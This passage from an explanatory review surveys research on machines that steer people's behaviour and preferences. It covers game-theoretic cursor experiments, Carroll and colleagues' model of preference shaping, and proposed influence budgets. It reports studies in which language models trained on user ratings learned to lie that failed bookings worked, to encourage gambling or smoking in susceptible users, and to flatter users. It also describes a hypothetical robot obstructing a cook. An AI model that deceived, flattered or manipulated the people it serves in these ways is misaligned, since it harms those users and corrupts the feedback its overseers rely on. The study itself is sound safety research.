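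This makes things worse for the machine. When L is 1, a person who plays perfectly moves 0.2 left for every 1 the machine shifts right. From this, the machine calculates that it should raise L to 1.17, and its model implies that the person will then move slightly left, to 0.195. But the new slope also changes what the person gains by moving the cursor, so their best position shifts right, to 0.244. The machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.031.

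The model describes how people respond to one rule, and the machine uses it to choose another. If the machine keeps re-estimating the model, the slope settles at about 1.35. Each side then correctly predicts how the other will respond, and acts as well as it can given that prediction. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The person's cost is lower than when the person leads, and the machine's cost more than doubles.

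Participants moved about 65% of the way from the person-led position to the predicted one, and the machine's slope moved about 89% of the way. These shares follow from the published test statistics. People's final positions differed significantly from the prediction (p = 0.02), but the way they responded to the machine did not (p = 0.31).

### A machine that tries out rules

The machine did much better when it used only its own costs and no longer modelled people. In this version, it ran one trial with slope L and another with a slightly different slope, compared its costs in the two, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost.

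For example, at a slope of 1 the person's best position is 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. At 1.1 the person moves to 0.23 and the machine's cost rises to 0.026, so the machine should lower the slope. With the step size that Chasnov and colleagues used, the next slope is 0.88. Repeating this step brings the slope to 5/11, or about 0.45, where the person's best position is 0 and the machine is at its optimum.

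By the last of ten rounds, people had moved about 78% of the way from the person-led outcome to the machine's optimum, and the machine's cost had fallen by about 79%. The researchers report that people's final positions did not differ significantly from the optimum (p = 0.07). They list 20 participants, but the published statistics for this experiment are consistent with each other only if the tests used about 10. With 20 people and the same average gap from the optimum, p would have been about 0.01. The machine had therefore probably not quite reached its optimum. Its final slope, which averaged about 0.53, also suggests this.

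The machine also reached its optimum when it started with a slope of 0, when the researchers moved the optimum to other nearby points, and when they used formulas of a different shape.

### Why responding well doesn't protect the person

When the machine follows the rule m = L · h, the person no longer chooses h against a fixed m. Their cost becomes

(½ − L/3 + 7L²/30) · h² + (2/15 − 22L/75) · h + 12/125

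The machine sets the shape of this curve by choosing L. At L = 5/11, the middle term disappears and the lowest point is at h = 0. A person who explores and finds the best position will therefore stop where the machine's cost is lowest.

The machine changes the person's cost of moving away from h = 0, but not the cost of staying there. At h = 0, m is also 0, so the person's cost is 0.096 whatever the slope. With a slope of 1, the person could lower that cost to 0.080 by moving to 0.2. With a slope of 5/11, the same move would raise it to 0.112.

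The right slope depends on the person's objective, and a designer who knew the formula for that objective could calculate the slope directly. The machine can find the slope without the formula because people's reactions already reflect their objectives. If a new slope brings people closer to the machine's target, the machine's own cost falls, and that is enough to determine which way to adjust the slope.

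But the machine must control something the person cares about. If the bar's height didn't depend on m, people would go to the position they liked best and stay there, whatever the slope.

It also depends on people responding to each new rule. Suppose someone kept the cursor at 0.2 in every trial. The machine's cost would be lowest at a slope of 1, so it would go on copying, and the person's cost would stay at 0.080. The person would benefit from refusing to adapt, as did the people who waited for HERB to give in. The participants had little chance to discover this, since they couldn't see m and played for less than seven minutes in total. Chasnov and colleagues accept that a person who reasoned about the machine's rule could reduce the machine's advantage, but add that the machine could then reason one level higher.

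The researchers describe the result as being at the person's expense, which is true compared with the person-led outcome. The person's cost rises from 0.080 to 0.096, which makes the bar about 10% taller. But at the Nash equilibrium their cost would have been 0.144, so someone who would otherwise have faced a slow copying machine is better off being steered. Whether the machine harms people therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

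### An assigned goal

The participants wanted a small bar because the instructions told them to, and they received $2 however well they did. Assigning the goal made the predictions testable, because the researchers knew what each person was supposed to minimise. It also means the experiments can't show how well the method would work on people with their own goals, which may be vaguer or change between trials. If someone's goal changed in the middle of a pair of trials, the machine would attribute the effect to the slope.

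The setting also suited the machine because participants controlled one number and watched one bar, and most people can find the lowest point of a smooth curve within 20 seconds. Someone choosing how to spend an evening has many more options and gets slower, less reliable feedback on whether they chose well.

The assigned goal stayed the same throughout, so the machine changed people's strategies but not their goal. People settled near −0.2, 0.2 or 0, depending on the machine they faced. A robot that saw only where the cursor stopped and ignored the machine would infer that they liked different parts of the screen.

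### Using the same method to help

A machine can also use people's responses to learn what *they* want. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the person and the machine the same cost, ½h² + ½m², but only the person could see it.

Suppose the machine starts with m at 0.6. While it stays there, the person's best position is h = 0. The machine then lets its action move with the cursor, so that m = h + 0.6. The person moves left to −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3, and the machine takes 0.3 as its new guess. The next round brings it to 0.15, so the error halves each time. The machine learns where the cost is lowest without ever learning the cost formula.

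In the simplest version, played by 80 people, the machine's estimates moved quickly from eight different wrong starting guesses to the right answer. The method also worked in three versions with more numbers to control, each played by 20 people. The researchers had again assigned the costs. They suggest trying the method on exoskeletons, where the cost could be the energy a person uses to walk. The machine could then help without measuring that energy, if people move in ways that reduce it.

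Skipping the estimate of the person's cost doesn't necessarily save time. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot that assisted people's wrist movements estimated their costs, and the estimate for a typical participant settled in about 20 seconds. The machine that tried out rules needed 20 trials, each about that long. An explicit estimate is also easier for a designer to check, as with HERB's estimate of α.

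Work with muscle signals comes closer to a real device. In *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues studied 14 people who used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a target. A program called a decoder turned the muscle signals into cursor movements and adapted to each person as they learned to use it. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Gillam's *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (2026).

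*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) tests part of the same prediction, that a designer can use game theory to work out how a machine's settings will change what people do. The decoder's learning rate could disrupt the joint adaptation. A penalty on the decoder's "effort" changed how much effort people made, but not how well they followed the target. The study doesn't test whether a machine can steer people against their own interests, because the person and the decoder shared the goal of following the target.

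Sam Burden, who worked on both this study and the bar experiments, told Gillam that a rehabilitation interface could get people to use their muscles in ways they find hard when simply told to. The extra effort would then be the purpose of the device. For someone who controls a prosthetic hand all day, that effort would be a drawback, and a designer who checked only how accurately the hand moved wouldn't notice it.

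## When a learning system gains by changing what a person wants

The people in the bar experiments kept their assigned goal throughout, but outside a laboratory people's goals can change too. A system scored on how well it satisfies someone can raise its score by giving them more of what they want, or by getting them to want something easier to provide. The second is preference shaping, influence that changes what a person wants and not only what they do.

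Carroll and colleagues proposed a model for this, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds one element to the ordinary kind:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the situations and actions, as before. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next situation and state of mind, so an action can change either. The same event can score well under one θ and badly under another, and the model does not specify which score should count.

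θ is broader than an objective, because it covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would rather not treat a new belief as a new reward function, but they expect that methods for learning rewards will often fail to separate the two.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is a man called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially hates conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores the next one at +100. If the system leaves him alone for a step, his original preferences return.

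Suppose the designers score every step by what Bob thinks at that step:

U = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t = 0 to H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account. Carroll and colleagues call this sum the real-time reward. They argue that a recommender system trained to maximise total clicks is in effect maximising the real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

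If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it earns −100 once and +100 at each of the other H − 1 steps, or 100(H − 2) in total. Leaving him alone also earns something. In a second example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing is worth 10 per step to someone in the original state of mind. The totals are then:

| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every time |
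|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

In the second example, an app nudges a tired woman to exercise. She dislikes the nudges until she has some energy, and then she wants them. Many people would approve of that influence, so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether a change is harmful.

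One reply is that if Bob really minded, he would give the first conspiracy theory a much lower score. Over 100 steps, he would have to score it below −8,900 to make leaving him alone the better plan. But the later Bob could exaggerate in the same way to keep getting conspiracy theories, and Carroll and colleagues see no point at which the two would stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which is contested in philosophy and economics.

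### Influence compared with what?

People's wants change even without machines, so Carroll and colleagues define influence against a baseline, which is how the person's state of mind would develop if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it makes some course of development more or less likely than under that baseline. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

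If the woman in the kitchen would have tired of the eco programme by spring without the robot arm, and she still tires of it by spring with the arm, the arm hasn't influenced her. If she would have tired of it but the arm's behaviour keeps her fond of it, the arm has influenced her, even though her preference looks steady. The definition also includes side effects, so a policy that changes her mind by accident counts, as long as all the best policies change it.

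The baseline is hard to define in practice. For a robot arm, "doing nothing" could mean standing still in the kitchen or never having been installed, and even a motionless arm by the sink might change how someone washes up. A news site has to show something. In their news example, Carroll and colleagues treat real news as the baseline, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Long horizons and short ones

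Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem that generalises Bob's case to problems with a finite number of situations, no randomness and two reward functions. The person starts with the first reward function, and a particular action in a particular situation permanently switches them to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximises the real-time reward causes the switch.

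The proof compares a cost that the system pays once with a gain that it collects at every later step. If influence costs C at the start and then brings in g more per step than leaving the person alone, it pays when

H > C / g

For Bob, the difference between the two plans is 90H − 200, so C is 200 and g is 90. The theorem doesn't strictly cover him, because he recovers when the system stops, but his arithmetic has the same form. Even a tiny gain can make influence score higher if the horizon is long enough. If the later Bob scored conspiracy theories at 11 instead of 100, barely more than the 10 for being left alone, influence would still score higher from 112 steps on, which is under four months at one step a day.

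Designers can rule out influence that takes many steps by keeping horizons short. A short horizon can also remove the incentive for influence that requires an initial loss of reward. But it leaves out harm that comes later, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of clickbait.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts a site scores a real news story at 6 and clickbait at 8. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader scores news at 2 and clickbait at 1. A news story restores their trust. A system that looks only one item ahead shows clickbait to a trusting reader and news to a disillusioned one, so its scores alternate between 8 and 2 and average 5. A system that looks two items ahead compares clickbait then news (8 + 2) with news then clickbait (6 + 8), so it shows news first. If it repeats this comparison before each item, it always shows news and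 averages 6.

Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system discover how to make people addicted, a strategy that takes too many steps for a system with a short horizon to find. No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, and lengthening it to stop one kind of influence may make another worthwhile.

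### A kitchen robot scored by approval

A robot can also change what a person wants by obstructing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person making soup in a simple cooking game. Each dish needs three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also gets up to one point of enjoyment each time they do a job they like. A cook who likes only carrying plates therefore gets 26 points from a dish, and one who likes only handling onions gets 28.

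In the model, doing a job makes the cook like it more, and each onion moves their taste half the remaining distance towards onions. If the robot simply stands in front of the plates for a while, a cook who likes only plates will still want to finish the soup, so they start on the onions. After three onions, their taste has moved 88% of the way. The robot can then take over the plates and collect almost two extra points per dish, a gain of less than 8%.

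Approval can also become easier to earn when the person's wishes stay the same. Suppose the woman in the kitchen scores the arm every evening, and it can either work in silence or chat. She prefers silence, but an evening of chat leaves her in a better mood the next day, when she scores everything higher:

| Her mood | Arm works in silence | Arm chats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |
| Good | 25 | 20 |

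A silent evening returns her to her ordinary mood. Ten silent evenings earn 50 points. Nine evenings of chat followed by a silent one earn 185. In either mood she would rather have silence, by the same 5 points, but an arm that maximises her total score will chat on every evening except the last. (The numbers come from an abstract example in which Carroll and colleagues show that maximising real-time reward can go against what every version of a person wants.)

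A robot arm that maximized only tonight's score would say nothing to change what the person wants. The problem arises when the arm also counts tomorrow's score and nobody checks why that score rose.

### How learning and shaping feed each other

A robot can influence a person by learning accurately and acting on what it has learned, even without a long planning horizon or a reward for steering anyone.

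Suppose the woman would choose eco on 55% of evenings, depending on her mood, and lets the arm choose for her. Suppose also that she comes to like what she is used to, so that each month her preference moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the arm has been running. These numbers are invented, but they show how the loop works:

1. The arm learns from her earlier choices that she wants eco 55% of the time.
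2. It can't tell which evenings those will be, so it runs eco every evening, which gives it the best chance of being right.
3. After a month of eco, she wants it 64% of the time.
4. The designers retrain the arm on her latest feedback. The new estimate is 64%, so the arm has even more reason to run eco every evening.
5. A month later the figure is 71%, and a month after that it is 77%.

Her approval has risen, and the data at each retraining have supported the arm's choice of eco. For a woman who started at 45%, the arm would have chosen the standard programme every evening. After three months she would want eco only 23% of the time, and the gap between the two women would have grown from 10 percentage points to 54.

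The arm's estimates of what she wants are correct throughout, whereas it would be misreading her if she picked eco only to stop its suggestions. Checking the estimates against fresh feedback wouldn't reveal a problem, because the arm has already changed the person giving it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. If the designers ask him again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the retrained system will supply them.

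Retraining can also turn a short-sighted system into a far-sighted one. Suppose the chatty arm's designers tell it to choose only tonight's action, but score that action by her approval over the next month. One evening the arm chats by accident, losing 5 points that night but gaining 20 the next, so chatting gets a higher score in the records. The next version chats more, and its records now include the results of chatting on consecutive evenings. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining should eventually lead to the same behaviour as planning over the whole month. They give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose each video by how long the user's whole session was likely to last.

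*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the process by which a system's own aims end up in its users' preferences after long use. Those preferences can then be used to justify what the system does.

### What systems learned from approval

The results so far are calculations of what a system would gain by influencing people. Training can reinforce this behaviour only if the system happens to try it during training, and real people may not change as easily as Bob. The best evidence on whether systems find such behaviour in training comes from chatbots.

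Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and retrained the models, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. The models at first behaved well in almost all cases, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

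In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another setting, users wanted support for habits such as smoking or gambling. The researchers made only 2% of these users reward the model for encouraging the habit. The model learned to encourage that 2% and went on giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

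The researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in these ways, so the experiments show that training can find such weaknesses, but not how common they are in people. Williams and colleagues call the result "feedback gaming", because the model exploited flaws in the feedback and didn't lastingly change what the user wanted. In a third setting, closer to Bob's case, undecided users asked whether to try something risky, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. More of them then went ahead, enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. But the researchers, who call this set-up unrealistic, had written the simulation so that users would enjoy it.

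The horizon in these experiments was only one or two replies. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase noticeably. So they found harmful behaviour at short horizons, but their results don't test the theorem about long ones.

Meta ran similar training with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would get a heart emoji. They used its predictions as part of the reward for two new versions, then randomly assigned users to one of these or to a version trained without the predictions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

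| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who hadn't finished. But if replies containing "bye" still got hearts at twice the average rate, the extra ones would add only about 2% to the number of hearts, so most of the 28% increase probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues describe.

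The random assignment provides a real baseline, which most studies of influence lack. But hearts are rare, at about one per thousand replies, so an increase of 28% means 28 more per 100,000. The smaller increase, of 9.7%, is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the test treats every prompt as independent even when the same person sent several. The experiment measured how often people gave hearts, not what they wanted before and after. The chatbot may have learned to please them or, like the chatty arm, to catch them when they were easily pleased.

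*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed what users had done 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model left people less inclined to behave considerately towards others. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reinforce the behaviour that had changed people's intentions. This is the most direct evidence here that people can approve of a system that influences them, although a changed intention about one quarrel is much less than a lasting change in what someone wants.

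The other study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked at ordinary use. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me".

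Those ratings don't show that the chatbot changed anyone. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who already wanted to be told what to do may have sought out such conversations and liked them. They also found that a model trained to rank helpful, honest and harmless answers higher sometimes ranked the riskier ones higher instead, so training on its rankings wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

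None of the four studies followed the same people through repeated rounds of training. They support separate parts of the loop, but none shows a real person's changed wants feeding back into a system that then changes the person further.

### Before and after using a robot

There is less evidence for robots. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* argues that robots could shape preferences more strongly than screens do, because people respond to a physical presence. It cites experiments in which people followed health instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. It also suggests that a robot could gain by making people more predictable, because their wishes would then be easier to anticipate.

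The article is a short position paper with no experiment, and it makes too strong a claim when it concludes that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), an exploratory study, asked people for their attitudes before and after they talked to a robot that made suggestions. The researchers found no sign that attitudes had changed. One participant said the robot wasn't persuasive at all, but had gone along with all three of its suggestions.

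Few studies of robots take even this basic step of measuring what people want before and after an interaction. More ask which robot people prefer. For example, *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* repeatedly asked participants which robot they would rather work with.

 

In this 2018 study, people's answers shifted toward a robot that predicted their goals as they gained experience over the trials. That is a change in which helper people want, and it is little evidence of whether their own goals changed. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people tried two versions of a robot system, half starting with each. Of the 29 who had a favourite, 13 chose the version they had met first and 16 chose the other, so there was no sign that first exposure created a preference. But a single session is probably too short for people to grow used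 to a robot. Even after three weeks with the museum's guide robot, it was unclear whether the blind visitors' preferences had changed.

A better test would randomly assign kitchens to two groups, with the robot arms using eco as the default in one and the standard programme in the other. Researchers would ask people about their preferences beforehand, remove the arms after a few months, and see which programme people then chose. If the groups differed, the arms would have influenced people's choices. Researchers would still have to ask why, because someone who keeps choosing eco may have grown fond of it, or may only have learned that it gets the glasses clean.

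Many robot designers deliberately try to influence people. The review *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes robots that encourage people to drink water by raising a cup as if to say "cheers" or by telling them that most others have already had a drink. In nine of the studies it covers (24%), the robot adapted its persuasion to the individual. Such a robot has to learn what persuades a particular person. If it also learns its goals from what that person does, it will treat each glass of water it persuades them to drink as evidence that they wanted it.

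## Which version of the person to serve, and how much influence to allow

Suppose a robot persuades a man to drink more water, and a few months later he is glad of it. He now approves of what the robot did, but given what he wanted at the time, it was pestering him. The designers could measure his earlier and present wishes perfectly and still not know which should count.

A person can also want a change and then dislike the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life.

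In the model, Derek scores each step of a poet's life at −10 once he is living it. Suppose also that he scores such a step at +10 while he still longs for poetry, that he scores ordinary life at 0 in either state, and that he returns to ordinary life and his longing as soon as the assistant stops encouraging him. If the assistant encourages him constantly for ten steps, he spends one in ordinary life and nine as a poet. The ten steps total +90 by the scores he started with and −90 by the scores he holds as a poet.

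### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose actions can change the person it serves, and each fails on at least one simple example. The examples in the table are Derek, Bob and the conspiracy theories, the news site with clickbait, and the app that nudges a tired woman to exercise.

| Objective | How it scores what happens | Reason for it | Where it fails |
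|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step by what the person wants at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Every step by what the person wants at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even sooner |
| Initial | Every step by what the person wanted at the start | If later wishes don't count, there seems to be no reason to change them | Makes Derek a poet and keeps him one |
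| Natural-shift | Each step by what the person would want by then if the system had always done nothing | People can change their minds, but the system's own influence doesn't count | Makes Derek a poet; always shows clickbait |
| Constrained | As real-time, but only for policies that leave the person's wishes to develop as they would have anyway | Rules out influence altogether | Never nudges the tired woman |
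| Myopic | Only the present step, by present wishes | A system that ignores the future can't plan to profit from changing someone | Shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts the site |
| Privileged | Every step by one set of wishes that the designer picks | Some wishes are better informed than others | Makes Derek a poet, if the designer picks his ambition |
| No version worse off | Allows only policies that every version of the person scores at least as high as doing nothing | Nobody loses from having the system | Never nudges the tired woman |

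The designer has to choose which objective to privilege, and may choose badly. Some philosophers would choose what a person would want if they were calm and fully informed, but that version of the person is hypothetical, so a robot can't ask them anything.

### Judging by the start or by the end

A robot that learns someone's objective from demonstrations and then pursues it is roughly using the initial objective, if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person. The person's later wishes don't affect its score, but it may still have a reason to change the person, because the best outcome by the old wishes may require it. Derek's assistant can get its 90 points only by making him a poet, so it will keep encouraging him however unhappy he becomes.

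A robot that serves a person's initial objective can also stop them from changing. In the soup-making game, suppose a cook who likes only carrying plates wanders over to the onions and decides to take one back to the pot, since they are going that way and it helps make the soup. Delivering that onion would move their taste halfway towards onions, and they would then rather work in the onion corner. But the robot serves their original taste, under which delivering onions brings no enjoyment, so it has a reason to block their way to the pot. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

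The final objective has the opposite weakness, because the system can choose its own judge. With Bob, one conspiracy theory is enough, since the Bob who has seen it scores it at +100. (With the real-time objective, it took three steps before influence paid.)

The best plan for Derek is stranger. The assistant encourages him at every step except the last. He spends nine steps as a poet and dislikes all of them, then returns to his old life, wants to be a poet again, and scores the whole period at +90. If the assistant had encouraged him at the last step too, he would have scored the period as an unhappy poet and given it −90.

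Training a robot on questionnaires that people fill in after each session comes fairly close to this objective. The robot could gain by improving people's mood shortly before they answer.

### Judging by the person who would have been

The natural-shift objective partly avoids both problems. Suppose the woman in the kitchen would have tired of the eco programme by spring even without the robot arm. Eco evenings then count in the arm's favour in winter and against it in summer, however the arm has affected her taste in the meantime. The objective therefore allows her to change her mind without rewarding the arm for making her easier to please.

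But it doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant, he would have kept longing to be a poet, so the assistant uses that longing to score a poet's life and pushes him to become one.

It does badly with the news site too. A site that never used clickbait would keep its readers' trust, and trusting readers prefer clickbait to real news. So the system shows clickbait every time and counts 8 points for each item, as a trusting reader would, although the actual reader is disillusioned by then and scores it at 1.

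The constrained objective handles both cases correctly because it forbids any departure from the natural course. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

### A veto for every version

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence when all versions of the person accept it. For each possible state of mind θ, a policy must satisfy

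expected total by R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total by R_θ if the system does nothing

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where switching to any other passing policy that helps one version of the person would hurt another. The system compares scores only within each version, so nobody has to decide whether a point from one version is worth the same as a point from another.

Their example is Taylor, who can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst. The rule therefore allows an assistant to push Taylor toward either career. It doesn't settle which, so an arbitrary tie-break in the software could decide the career Taylor ends up in.

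Cases like Taylor's may be rare. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always passes the test and that the rule would often recommend it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, but suggest that if no other action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Every version of the person that the system *could* bring about also has a veto, even if the system never brings that version about. Suppose a system could show Bob a documentary that debunks conspiracy theories. Bob would enjoy it, but if he had become a conspiracy theorist, he would hate it. Because the system could turn him into one, that objection is enough to rule the documentary out.

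No adjustment to the formulas will solve the whole problem, because Bob's case and the exercise app have the same scores. Someone who approves of the nudge to exercise but objects to the conspiracy theories is relying on other facts, such as whether the person asked for help or whether the system misled them.

### Penalising departures from a baseline

A designer who can't choose between versions of a person can give weight to several. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. They describe each item by a list of numbers, x, and each user's preferences by a list of the same length, u. The user's value for the item is x · u, which means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up. The distance between what happened to a user and a "safe" course of change is

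D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ(safe) ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picked at step t, uₜ is what they wanted by then, and uₜ(safe) is what they would have wanted on the safe course. D is large when users like what they picked much more than they would have if the system hadn't changed what they wanted.

The researchers used two safe courses for a person's preferences. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they change as they would if the recommender showed items at random. The distance from each course is the ordinary score, based on the person's current preferences, minus the score the same items would get under that course's preferences. Subtracting a third of each distance from the ordinary score leaves a third of the sum of the three scores, and the penalised recommenders learned to maximise that sum.

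| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-course preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned far ahead pleased its users most, but the items they chose had no value by their original preferences. The recommender that looked only one step ahead also changed users' preferences, but less.

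The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's current score by 30%, a reduction Carroll and colleagues call slight. It also made the recommender serve people's initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). This is the intended result if the recommender caused the change in preferences, but it is a mild form of lock-in for a user whose preferences changed for other reasons.

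The simulation's design favoured the penalty because the researchers had made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender would gain by moving people towards those preferences. The researchers acknowledge that not every real setting gives a system this incentive.

Outside a simulation, nobody can look up a user's preferences, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate what a user wants next. They used 7,500 histories of ten choices each and assumed that people choose roughly by the noisily rational formula. They could then simulate a recommender before releasing it by repeatedly predicting a user's preferences, generating the items on offer and simulating a choice.

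The predictions correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but the amounts could be far off. For an unpenalised recommender trained entirely on simulated choices, the network estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Such estimates are good enough for choosing the better of two systems, but not for enforcing a fixed limit on influence.

### A budget for influence

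Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit. They compare what a person is expected to want at time t under the system's policy, π, and under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] )

The function d measures the distance between the two. The designer then sets a budget, B, for the total and a cap, δ_max, for each step:

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t

Take the woman whose preference moves a fifth of the way each month towards whatever the arm runs. If she chose for herself, she would go on wanting eco on 55% of evenings. With an arm that always runs eco, the gap grows like this:

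| Month | Wants eco, with the arm | Wants eco, without it | Gap, Δ(t) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55% | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 71% | 55% | 16 | 25 |
| 3 | 77% | 55% | 22 | 47 |

With a cap of 10 points and a budget of 30, the arm exceeds the cap in the second month and the budget in the third.

Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how *fast* someone changes, but it limits how far they are from the baseline. In the example, her preference moved 9 points in the first month and 7 in the second, yet only the second month breaks the cap. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap the change in the gap, Δ(t) − Δ(t−1).

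The budget has a similar flaw, because it counts a lasting change again at every step. If a robot shifts someone's taste by 5 points once and then leaves them alone, it will have used 60 points of the budget after a year. A robot that gives a child a lasting taste for vegetables would eventually exceed any fixed budget, while a strong influence that soon wears off might stay within it.

Averages can hide influence too. Suppose a woman starts with no preference, and the arm tosses a coin once to pick a programme, then runs it every evening. After three months she wants eco either 74% or 26% of the time. Averaged over the two outcomes, her preference is still 50%, so the gap is zero. The definition in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper would count this as influence, because it compares the probabilities of whole courses of preference change.

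A designer could fix all three problems. Kanwal and Tran call their formulation a sketch and leave open the distance, the baseline and the size of the budget.

### Taking the measurements on a robot

Where a system can't observe preferences, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. In the kitchen, the arm could ask the woman once a week to pick a programme for a standard load, without suggesting one. For the table-carrying task, after people have worked with HERB, researchers could let them turn the table with a robot that follows either way and see which direction they choose.

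One household gives too little information to enforce a tight limit. With four free choices a month, the standard error of the woman's measured preference would be about 24 percentage points, while the cap is 10. With one free choice from each of 200 homes that have an arm and 200 that don't, the standard error of the gap between the two groups falls to about 5 points. A limit like this is therefore easier to enforce on a product than on one robot's relationship with one person. The manufacturer would also have to compare how much preferences vary among homes with an arm and among homes without one, since the arm might push some people towards eco and others away from it.

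The homes without an arm are the baseline in that comparison. The equivalent of the recommender study's random baseline would be an arm that picks the programme at random, which is harmless for dishwashers but a bad idea for anything that moves near people. The researchers would have preferred to compare with a user who could see and consider everything on offer, and used random items as a practical substitute. For the woman who starts at 55%, the choice of baseline hardly matters. A random arm would bring her to about 53% in three months, making the gap 24 points instead of 22.

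The choice of baseline makes a large difference. If the manufacturer compares a new arm with last year's model, and both always run eco, the gap is zero no matter how much the two arms have changed people.

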